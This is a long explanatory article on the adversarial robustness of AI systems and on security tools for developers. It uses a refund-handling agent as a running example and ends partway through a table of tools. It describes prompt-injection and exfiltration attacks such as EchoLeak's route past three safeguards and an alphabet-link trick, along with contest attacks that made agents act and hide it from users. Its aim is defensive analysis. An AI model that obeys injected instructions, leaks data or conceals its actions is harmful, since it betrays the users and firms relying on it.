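# Adversarial Robustness of AI Systems in Production, and Security Tools for the Developers Who Build Them

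## What it means for an AI system to be robust against attack

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Every system built by machine learning makes mistakes, and developers usually estimate how many by running it on a sample of the inputs they expect. An attacker can search for an input that causes a mistake and then send only that input, so the estimate doesn't show how often the system will fail under attack. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that misbehaviour on harmless input is conventionally classed as an AI safety problem and misbehaviour on malicious input as an AI security problem, though the border is blurry.

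A classifier that withstands random noise can still fail when much smaller changes are designed to fool it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) covered images of handwritten digits in random noise until people could hardly read them. Software still classified 51% of them correctly. When the researchers instead used changes about one-sixteenth as large, designed for the particular classifier under test, it got none right. They called such inputs "adversarial examples", and the meaning has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes a natural-looking input, made by a small and well-crafted change to a real one, that leads the model to a wrong output.

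### Average case and worst case

Let x be an input, y the right answer to it, and θ the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function L(θ, x, y) gives a penalty that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The average-case loss is the expected penalty over inputs as they naturally arrive. Ordinary training tries to make it small, and accuracy on a test set is a rough measure of it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the expectation:

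$$R_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta \in S}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr]$$

Here E is the expected value over natural inputs and their correct answers, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and δ is one such change. The formula takes the largest loss that any allowed change can cause for each input, then averages these losses over all inputs. For images, researchers commonly let the attacker change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps out of 255. The picture still looks the same to a person, so the correct answer stays the same.

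A simple classifier shows how much more a worst-case change can do than random noise. Suppose a program tells a 3 from a 7 by multiplying the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. A positive total means 7 and a negative one means 3. An attacker who may shift each pixel by at most ε does the most damage by shifting every pixel by the full ε in the direction that moves the total toward the wrong answer. The total then moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and a shift of 0.01 (on a scale from black at 0 to white at 1), the total moves by about 0.8. In a colour photograph with 150,000 pixel values and the same average weight, the same invisible shift moves the total by 150. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because some pixels raise the total while about as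 many lower it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked a classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images, but 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves the digits readable. For a classifier this simple, the attack is provably the most damaging one that shifts no pixel by more than that amount. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as 0, the average-case loss is therefore 0.016 and the worst-case loss 0.99.

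In a large network, finding the allowed change to an image that raises the loss most requires a search. The usual method computes which small change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, brings the result back inside the allowed set, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues started this search from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that other attacks using the same kind of information would do little better. They then trained networks on the attacked images, a method called adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network was 46% accurate under the attack.

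Nine years of work have improved that figure but have not closed the gap. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary image classifiers, lists a leading robust model with 93.6% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 75.28% under attack. Robustness also reduced accuracy on clean images, by an average of 5.85 percentage points among the ten most robust models.

A test gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because a search can miss the worst input. The attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach their goal, also depends on which attacks the tester tried and how hard they tried. A firm that sees a 1% success rate may still know little about its risk from a patient attacker. If attempts are independent, someone who makes a hundred of them at that rate has a 63% chance of at least one success.

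### Why language models fit the formula badly

A firm might run an assistant built on a large language model, a network trained to continue text. The assistant reads emails from suppliers, looks up the orders they mention, and can issue a refund when, for instance, a supplier has paid a delivery charge twice. A model that can call tools like this is an agent. In Rescorla's general description of agents, a wrapper program sends the model the request and a list of available tools. If the model outputs a specially structured request for a tool, the wrapper runs that tool and returns the result to the model, often without notifying anyone. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary reply.

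Computing a worst-case loss for this assistant requires the set S of allowed changes and the loss L. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argued that the field has agreed on neither for language models. An altered photograph has to stay close to the original, but a supplier's email has no original and can contain any text, so researchers usually leave the set unbounded. But if every input that produces harmful text counts as an attack, so does a request to repeat a harmful sentence the user has just typed, and researchers learn nothing when that request succeeds.

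The loss is no easier to pin down. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, asked in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, for the mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. He did not know how to write it. In practice testers often hand the judgement to another language model, and Rando and colleagues list what goes wrong:

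- Many such judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when the content is harmless.
- An attack that deceives the tested model may deceive the judge as well, so that the tester records a failure.
- A defence that uses the same judge as its own filter gets a perfect score by construction.

A model that refuses every request would look perfectly safe, so testers also have to measure usefulness, which is nearly as hard to define as safety.

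Rando and colleagues report the view that stopping jailbreaks may in principle be simpler than defending an image classifier, because the developer has to prevent one kind of behaviour, whereas a classifier must give the right answer on every input. Carlini granted that text offers an attacker far fewer dimensions than an image does, but he worried about how to check defences. He could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked, and he thought nobody could do that for a language model.

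A firm can count the refund assistant's failures because its records show whether money went to someone with no claim to it. The remaining difficulty is that the firm can't list all the emails that might cause such a payment.

### Who attacks whom, and when

Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what they want. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts the goals of attackers of generative AI into four groups: making the system unavailable, making it work against its purpose, extracting private information, and getting past its owner's restrictions on its use. Threat models also distinguish white-box attackers, who know the model's internals, from black-box attackers, who can only send inputs and watch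 outputs, though many real cases lie between. For the refund assistant, one threat model might describe a stranger who can email the firm, sees neither the model nor its instructions, and wants a refund that the firm does not owe.

Four kinds of attack recur in the literature. They differ mainly in who carries them out, whom they harm, and when in the system's life they occur.

| Attack | Who attacks whom | Stage | With the refund assistant |
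|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A user attacks the developer's restrictions | In use | A clerk talks the assistant into a refund above the permitted limit |
| Prompt injection | A third party attacks the user or the firm, through content that the model processes | In use | A supplier's email contains hidden text that orders a refund |
| Data poisoning | Someone who can influence the training data attacks everyone who later relies on the model | Training | Doctored past cases teach the model to approve any claim with a certain phrase |
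| Model theft | Someone with access to the model attacks its owner | In use | A competitor sends many queries to work out how the model works inside |

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's email in one stream of text, with no separate channel for commands. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a program runs text typed into a web form as a database command. In many prompt injection attacks, the victim is an ordinary user who has done nothing wrong.

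Authors use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. Vassilev and colleagues also use the term "direct" prompt injection when the user supplies the text that overrides the developer's instructions, and "indirect" when the instructions are planted in outside content. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes the terms by effect. A jailbreak makes a model violate its safety policy, while prompt injection makes it treat an attacker's content as instructions, and one attack can do both.

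Poisoning happens earliest and may go undetected the longest, since a poisoned model can behave normally until the trigger phrase appears. Experiments suggest that an attacker may need to poison only a small part of the training data. Model theft, called model extraction in the literature, has so far recovered only parts of models. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that used ordinary queries to derive the internal width and one layer of commercial language models whose owners had kept both secret.

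### From spam filters to agents

The problem is older than modern neural networks. By 2004 researchers had shown that senders could disguise messages to get them past the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues, and independently a group led by Battista Biggio, found inputs that fooled a model by holding the model fixed and adjusting the input until the answer changed. Szegedy and colleagues also found that an example computed against one network often fooled another, even one trained on different data, so an attacker could develop attacks using a substitute model.

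Researchers proposed many defences, but most were later broken. One study bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another broke thirteen defences with adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed for each particular defence. In one case, a defence presented at a leading security conference had a test that showed accuracy rising under attack. That made no sense, so Carlini reversed the direction of the search by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%. By his count, researchers had written more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress. Adversarial training is among the few approaches that have held up, but it requires extra computing time and reduces accuracy.

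In 2018 IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that gathered published attacks and defences behind a common programming interface. Developers could use it to run known attacks against a model without rebuilding them from the papers. Early toolkits dealt mainly with classifiers, where successful attacks are easy to count.

Researchers then turned to language models, which people can attack by typing text, without any mathematics. Most defences for these models have also failed so far. Attacks on agents can do even more harm. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

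### How a software team ships a change

Whether developers can get better tools than this depends partly on where a tool fits into their working day. Most teams ship software in a fixed series of steps. Suppose a developer on the refund assistant rewrites its instructions to let it approve claims of up to 200 euros without asking a clerk.

1. **Commit.** The developer records the change in a version-control system, which keeps a history of every file and of who altered it.
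2. **Review.** A colleague reads the change and approves it or sends it back.
3. **Build pipeline.** A server assembles the new version and tests it automatically. Some of these are regression tests, stored checks that a fault once found has not come back. A release gate stops the version if a required test fails.
4. **Release.** The team puts the new version into production, often for a small share of users first.
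5. **Monitoring.** Logs and alerts show how the system behaves in use. If something goes wrong, the team restores the previous version and repairs the fault, and ideally the repair adds a new regression test.

This routine assumes that a program's behaviour changes only when somebody changes the program and that a repeated test gives the same result, but neither is reliably true of the refund assistant. If the firm rents its model from an outside provider, the provider may update it without notice, and the assistant would then behave differently even though no one at the firm had changed its code. Rando and colleagues blame such updates for irreproducible results. Many models also give different outputs to the same input, as Rescorla notes, so a malicious email that fails once in testing may succeed when the supplier sends it again.

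## Why deployment makes deliberate attacks more pressing

If attackers can still fool current models, deployment makes the problem more pressing by giving them a motive and repeated access. A supplier who fools the refund assistant with an email gains nothing while the assistant is a prototype, but can make money once it handles the firm's real accounts. Agents act with real permissions, so their mistakes have consequences outside the conversation. Many products use the same few models, so one weakness can recur in all of them. Models and their instructions also change so often that a single audit is soon out of date.

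Figures on how many firms run agents are imprecise. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function and 62% were experimenting with agents. An experiment can be a trial by three employees, so the survey doesn't show how many firms let an agent handle real money or customer data.

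### How often attackers still succeed

The best public evidence comes from contests. Dziemian and colleagues report on one in which 464 people tried to hijack agents that ran on 13 models. The security firm Gray Swan held it with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several large AI developers. In each of 41 scenarios, the agent carried out an ordinary task for a user, and the participant controlled one piece of outside text that the agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. In one scenario, the agent sorted a user's mail, and the participant had to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

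Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, because participants could read the conversation beforehand and knew which action to trigger. A stranger who emails the refund assistant knows much less. But the averages include beginners' attempts and first drafts, and a few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes. An expert with the same information would beat the average, so the rates are not an upper bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

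An earlier and larger contest suggests that hidden instructions work better than direct requests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants against 22 models, of which over 62,000 succeeded. Participants trying to make an agent reveal confidential information succeeded 7.8% of the time when they addressed the agent directly, and 29.8% of the time when they planted the instruction in outside content. The refund assistant is exposed to the second kind of attack whenever it opens an email.

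### Whether better models solve the problem

Newer models resist these attacks better. Developers report their tests in system cards, which they publish when they release a model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 from a Gray Swan benchmark, which measures the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

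| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate fell from 0.5% for Opus 4.8 to 0.2% for Opus 5. Browser agents did better still. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 browser scenarios. This is strong evidence of progress, but attacks could still succeed occasionally. If the scenarios were independent samples and the true success rate were 2.3%, all 129 attacks would still fail about one time in twenty. According to the same article, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that developers may never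 fully solve prompt injection.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of indirect attacks, which arrive through emails, web pages, files and other outside content. Two other versions, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol against indirect attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, the other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse than Sol, so a firm would choose a different version depending on which test it used. TechRepublic also warns that the percentages are not probabilities of a breach in production.

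OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol. This is the company's own assessment, and it doesn't show how well Astra resists prompt injection. In its alignment section, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to tests against attackers.

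Buyers also have trouble comparing developers, because not all of them publish the same test results. A mid-2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic gave results for repeated attack attempts on Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and Google published no prompt injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Even for one model, the attack success rate depends on which attacks are counted. Opus 4.5 failed on 0.5% of all attempts in the contest, but on 2.5% when Dziemian and colleagues tested it with a selection of attacks that had already worked on at least one model.

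Models also don't automatically become more robust as they become more capable. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an attack on a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The attacking program was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train its opponent, and it won 97% of their games. In the contest, models' scores on difficult science questions were only weakly related to their resistance to attack, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 answered about equally many of those questions correctly, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The difference seems to depend more on how a developer trains its models than on their general ability, so a firm can't assume that a more capable version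 will be safer.

### What repeated attempts add

Suppose a supplier keeps sending malicious emails. Each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

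This gives the earlier figure of 63% for 100 attempts at a 1% success rate. At the same rate, the attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an even chance in 69. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate from tests with an adaptive attacker and describes it as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". If p is 0.2%, as it is for a single attempt against Opus 5, the chance is still 18% after 100 attempts and 86% after 1,000. One person can write 100 emails in a week, and a program can send thousands.

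The assumption of independence can make these figures too high. If one of 100 firms has an assistant that always obeys a certain hidden instruction, and the other 99 have assistants that never do, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who sends that instruction to every firm 100 times still succeeds at only one of them, because repeating it doesn't change the outcome at any firm. Real tests show a milder form of this effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from a set of very strong attacks: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The formula would predict 38% after ten attempts, which is close, but 99% after 100, which is far too high.

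Assuming that attempts are independent can also make the figures too low, because attackers learn. In the contest, successes against most models kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants did not run out of ideas. Against several of the weaker models, successes rose faster after some thousands of attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective method and reused it. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Once someone has broken Opus 4.5 with a message, the odds of that message working again are therefore closer to one in two than to one in 200.

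A firm can limit k, the number of attempts an attacker gets, for instance by blocking a sender after several suspicious emails. But the attacker can switch to a new email address for almost nothing. The firm also has to count the messages that arrive in normal business, because an agent that reads thousands of outside messages a day gives attackers many chances even if each attempt rarely succeeds.

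### What a deceived agent can do

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described three capabilities of an agent that together let an attacker steal data. Willison is a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". The refund assistant has all three:

- **Access to private data.** It can look up orders, prices and suppliers' bank details.
- **Exposure to untrusted content.** It reads emails that any stranger can send.
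- **A way to send data out.** It replies to those emails.

A supplier could therefore hide an instruction in an invoice query that makes the assistant include a competitor's prices in its reply. The firm can prevent this theft by removing any one of the three capabilities. Willison considers the outgoing channel the easiest to close in most products, and the firm could close it by having a clerk send every reply. That would not stop a false refund, which requires only that the assistant read the attacker's email and have permission to pay.

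The best-documented case in an office product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about something else, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and follows the instructions. It writes confidential data into the web address of an image and puts the image in its answer. When the employee's software tries to load the image, it sends the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

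Microsoft had placed defences along this route, and the attack got past each of them:

- A classifier looked for injected instructions, but this email read like a request to its human recipient.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them.
- The chat window loaded images only from approved domains, but an approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request.

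Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published it, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to extract data from a production system. Whether it was the first depends on which cases count, since Willison lists similar exploits against ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and other products from 2023 and 2024.

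A year later, in May 2026, Willison described a similar leak in another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain outside images, so a user who opened an email could unknowingly send an attacker download links for their files. In July 2026 he described an attack on Anthropic's Claude chat assistant. Anthropic let the assistant open only web addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, but made an exception for links on pages the assistant had already opened. A researcher built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet, and the assistant spelled out the user's name by following them. The researcher also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

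Developers have started to address the outgoing channel directly. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that ChatGPT can make. Hidden instructions can still distort an answer, but they have fewer ways to send data to an attacker. Willison welcomed it and pointed out what it implies about ChatGPT's default settings. Anthropic claims near-complete success in defending its coding agent, after a firm it commissioned made 720 attack attempts across 72 scenarios and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that such a safeguard would detect a malicious software package if a project's normal instructions included running it.

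### One weakness in many products

A flaw in a widely used model may let an attacker target every product that runs on it, rather than the single firm exposed by a flaw in its own software. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that an image altered to fool one network often fooled another, and the contest shows something similar for agents.

Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that an attack strong enough to beat a well-trained model exploits something basic about how language models follow instructions.

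One participant's template, which tells the agent that it is inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models with only small wording changes. These results may overstate how easily attacks spread, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. The most successful methods also differed between agents that call business tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a screen. A firm can't conclude that its product is vulnerable just because another product with the same model was.

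Attackers can prepare more easily when a firm uses a model that they can also subscribe to. Someone who wants a fraudulent refund can first practise on their own subscription. The failed attempts never reach the firm, so it cannot stop them by blocking suspicious senders.

### Why a single audit goes out of date

An audit covers one model version with one set of instructions and settings, and changing any of these can change the result. When Dziemian and colleagues ran their selected attacks on two generations of Google's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 16%. Kimi K2 failed 30% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 35% when it did not. A firm that replaces an expensive model with a cheaper one from the same developer may lose protection. In the contest, attackers succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of its family, more than twice as often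 as against Opus 4.5.

Sometimes a system becomes vulnerable even though nobody has changed it. In 2025 researchers at Noma Security attacked Agentforce, an AI agent from the business software company Salesforce. The agent's interface could load images only from a list of trusted domains, but the registration of one of them had expired. The researchers registered that domain and showed that the agent would send them details of potential customers. An auditor who had checked the list before the registration expired would have found nothing wrong.

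Attack methods change as well. Dziemian and colleagues intend to hold new contests every quarter because a fixed set of attacks soon becomes a poor test of current models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists outside checks before release, including a test from Gray Swan's prompt injection contest and a public bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws. Audits are still useful, but firms need to repeat them when the system or the known attacks change.

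### When better design is enough

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) accept that models remain easy to fool, but they do not think most firms should respond by building robust ones, because changing the surrounding system can often remove the risk for less money.

Their argument begins with a cost model for classifiers. Let A be an ordinary model's accuracy, q the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a firm loses by switching to a robust model. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs, and that a successful attack harms the firm as much as an ordinary mistake. Switching is then worthwhile only when z is smaller than q × A. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the loss must be less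 than 0.95 percentage points. The ten most robust image classifiers in the comparison mentioned earlier lose 5.85 points on average. Raff and colleagues add that training a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

They acknowledge that equal costs are unrealistic. A customer who receives money by mistake may return it, whereas a fraudster may have moved it abroad. If an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same reasoning gives a largest acceptable loss of accuracy of

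$$z = \frac{q\,A\,r}{1-q+q\,r}$$

In the example, this limit rises to 8.7 points when an attack costs ten times as much and to 48 points when it costs 100 times as much. The robust classifier then becomes worthwhile, excluding training costs. The decision therefore depends on how much an attacker can take, which varies greatly between a film recommender and a payment system.

Raff and colleagues also argue that attackers take the easiest route. Someone who wants to falsify a diagnosis can edit the patient's record more easily than alter a scan to fool a classifier. In a review of eight well-known cases, they found that robust models would help most where attackers had already stolen data or could take the product apart, as with antivirus software on a home computer. They preferred simpler remedies elsewhere. In one case, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face recognition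 check at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues would have had people register in person and receive a cryptographic key.

The same approach suits the refund assistant. Ordinary code can check the accounts to see whether a supplier paid a delivery charge twice, and can restrict refunds to the bank account on file. An instruction hidden in an email then can't cause a payment to a stranger, even if the model follows it.

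Another objection is that criminals have rarely used many of the attacks in the literature. Raff and colleagues found few malicious cases outside research, and Microsoft knew of no victims of EchoLeak. The delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service bot in January 2024 after customers got it to swear, which was embarrassing but not costly. Willison, who takes the danger seriously, told *The Economist* in September 2025 that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this".

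The lack of reported large-scale refund fraud is more reassuring than the lack of reported data leaks, because stolen money eventually shows up as a loss in a firm's accounts. The contest rewarded attacks that left no trace in the agent's reply, and the EchoLeak email told Copilot not to mention the email, so a firm could lose data this way without noticing.

The argument that attackers have easier routes than attacking the model is also dated. Raff and colleagues first made it in 2023, before firms commonly gave language models tools, and their cases involve spam filters, malware detectors, translation, and face and voice recognition. An attack on an agent that reads email may require only an email and some persistence. Raff and colleagues themselves classify misleading a running model from outside as a realistic threat. They expect attacks on models to become the easiest route eventually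 if firms improve only their conventional security. They already recommend that governments, banks, and companies whose models other firms build into their products make robustness a priority.

There is less disagreement about the remedy than the title of their paper suggests. Willison wants firms to remove one of the three dangerous capabilities, and Dziemian and colleagues call for systems that keep untrusted text away from an agent's decisions. Such measures make systems somewhat less useful, and OpenAI's head of security has said that Lockdown Mode is not meant for everyone. For the refund assistant, the accounts can confirm a double payment, but they can't confirm a supplier's claim that a returned pallet was already broken. If the firm wants the assistant to settle such claims without a clerk, it has to rely on the model's judgement of text the claimant wrote.

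## The case for security-style tools, and where the comparison with software fails

A firm that lets the refund assistant settle claims on its own has to test it against attackers, but the firm probably has no specialist in attacks on AI. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports a survey in which 10% of companies had a dedicated AI security team (a CISO is a chief information security officer). In most organisations, ordinary IT or security staff did the work. Microsoft's *The Security Transformation* reports that 45% of respondents had such a team and another 35% planned one, which still leaves more than half without one. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of companies or counted different things as a team.

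Knowing machine learning well doesn't necessarily make a developer think about attackers. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Those with a security background worried more about attacks on models, while a machine learning background had no statistically significant link with such worries. The sample is too small to settle the matter, and the link with machine learning work experience narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. But *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) also concludes from earlier studies that practitioners' security awareness is generally low, and that security depends largely on this awareness because standards are inadequate.

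This shortage is an argument for tools, because a specialist can write an attack or a check once and every team that runs the tool benefits. If the build pipeline sends several hundred malicious emails to each new version of the refund assistant, a developer who changes the assistant's instructions doesn't have to know how to write one or remember to run the test.

### What firms lacked in 2020

Software companies have been through something similar. In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread by exploiting an error in a single line of Microsoft's web server software. The following January Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months while security experts and developers worked together to fix known flaws. This led to the Security Development Lifecycle, a routine that puts security checks at each stage of building a product.

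Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* that Windows Vista had 45% fewer reported vulnerabilities than Windows XP, and SQL Server 2005 had 91% fewer than SQL Server 2000. They work for Microsoft, which makes both products. Much else changed between those versions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the routine. By 2020, 122 organisations used some form of it.

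Kumar and colleagues studied whether firms protected machine learning in the same way. At each of 28 organisations, they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently counting the three that gave no usable answer.) Only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said these attacks looked "futuristic" and worried mainly about phishing and malware.

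The sample left out startups and leaned towards banks, hospitals, governments and security companies, which one would expect to be better prepared than most. Kumar and colleagues name three free testing libraries that could attack a model, including IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. They hoped developers would build such tools into the pipeline, so that engineers would not have to learn a separate process. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries were already hardened against attack. Ten organisations used machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to make it robust.

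When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose data poisoning and six chose model theft. Their answers predate the term "prompt injection", which dates from 2022, so nobody could choose it.

Since then firms have begun to check AI products before using them. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. Such a process can be anything from a supplier questionnaire to weeks of attacks by experts, and surveys that ask about particular measures give lower figures. BetaNews reports that 28% of organisations had completed a full AI-specific security assessment in mid-2025. According to TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls report finds*, 56% had no formal security tests for their generative AI applications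 or tested only occasionally, and only 17% had broadly deployed controls on inputs, outputs and tool use. Both figures come from a survey by Check Point, a security company that sells such products.

Better tools would remove only some of the obstacles. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers about why their companies left models undefended. One reason was a lack of motivation and teaching material within the company. The interviewees also couldn't judge how much risk their systems faced, and their employers' structures and goals favoured other work. Developers can learn about attacks and get a rough measure of risk from a test in the pipeline, but a manager can still go ahead with a release when the test fails.

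### Extending the routine to machine learning

Some researchers have therefore tried to organise the people as well as the tools. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, assign security duties to eight roles, from the business manager who sets policy to an engineer who handles incidents. They match threats to the stages of a model's life and analyse them with STRIDE, an established checklist of six kinds of threat. For the refund assistant, the checklist might produce this:

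- **Spoofing.** Someone poses as a known supplier.
- **Tampering.** Someone alters the past cases on which the model trains.
- **Repudiation.** The logs don't show which email led to a refund, so the sender can deny it.
- **Information disclosure.** The assistant reveals a supplier's bank details.
- **Denial of service.** A flood of long emails uses up the firm's budget for the model.
- **Elevation of privilege.** An email makes the assistant pay out money that the sender has no right to move.

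The exercise needs no knowledge of neural networks, and a team can do it before writing any code, but it doesn't estimate how likely each attack is to work. Zhang and colleagues tested their framework on a pedestrian detection system and found that security measures had to be balanced against performance. One case study can't show whether ordinary teams would keep up the routine. A firm with three developers can't give each of the eight roles to a different person, so it would have to automate much of the work.

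### Which security tools have a counterpart

The table pairs eight familiar security tools with what a team can use for an AI system.

| Security tool | What it does for ordinary software | Counterpart for AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Searches code for dangerous patterns without running it | Scans of the code around a model and of code that the model writes | The model's own behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which contain no faulty line to point at |
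| Fuzzing | Feeds a program masses of odd inputs until it crashes | Programs that send a model many hostile inputs | A deceived model doesn't crash, so something has to judge its answers |
| Dependency scanning | Compares outside code packages with a list of known flaws | Inventories and scans of outside models, data and plugins | A poisoned model may match nothing on any list |
| Code signing | Shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since | Signatures on model files | A valid signature doesn't show what the model learned in training |
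| Regression tests | Check that an old fault has not come back | Stored attacks that the pipeline replays against each version | The same attack may fail today and succeed tomorrow, and a reworded one may succeed at once |
| Firewall | Blocks network traffic according to set rules | Filters on a model's inputs and outputs | Attackers can express one instruction in endless ways |
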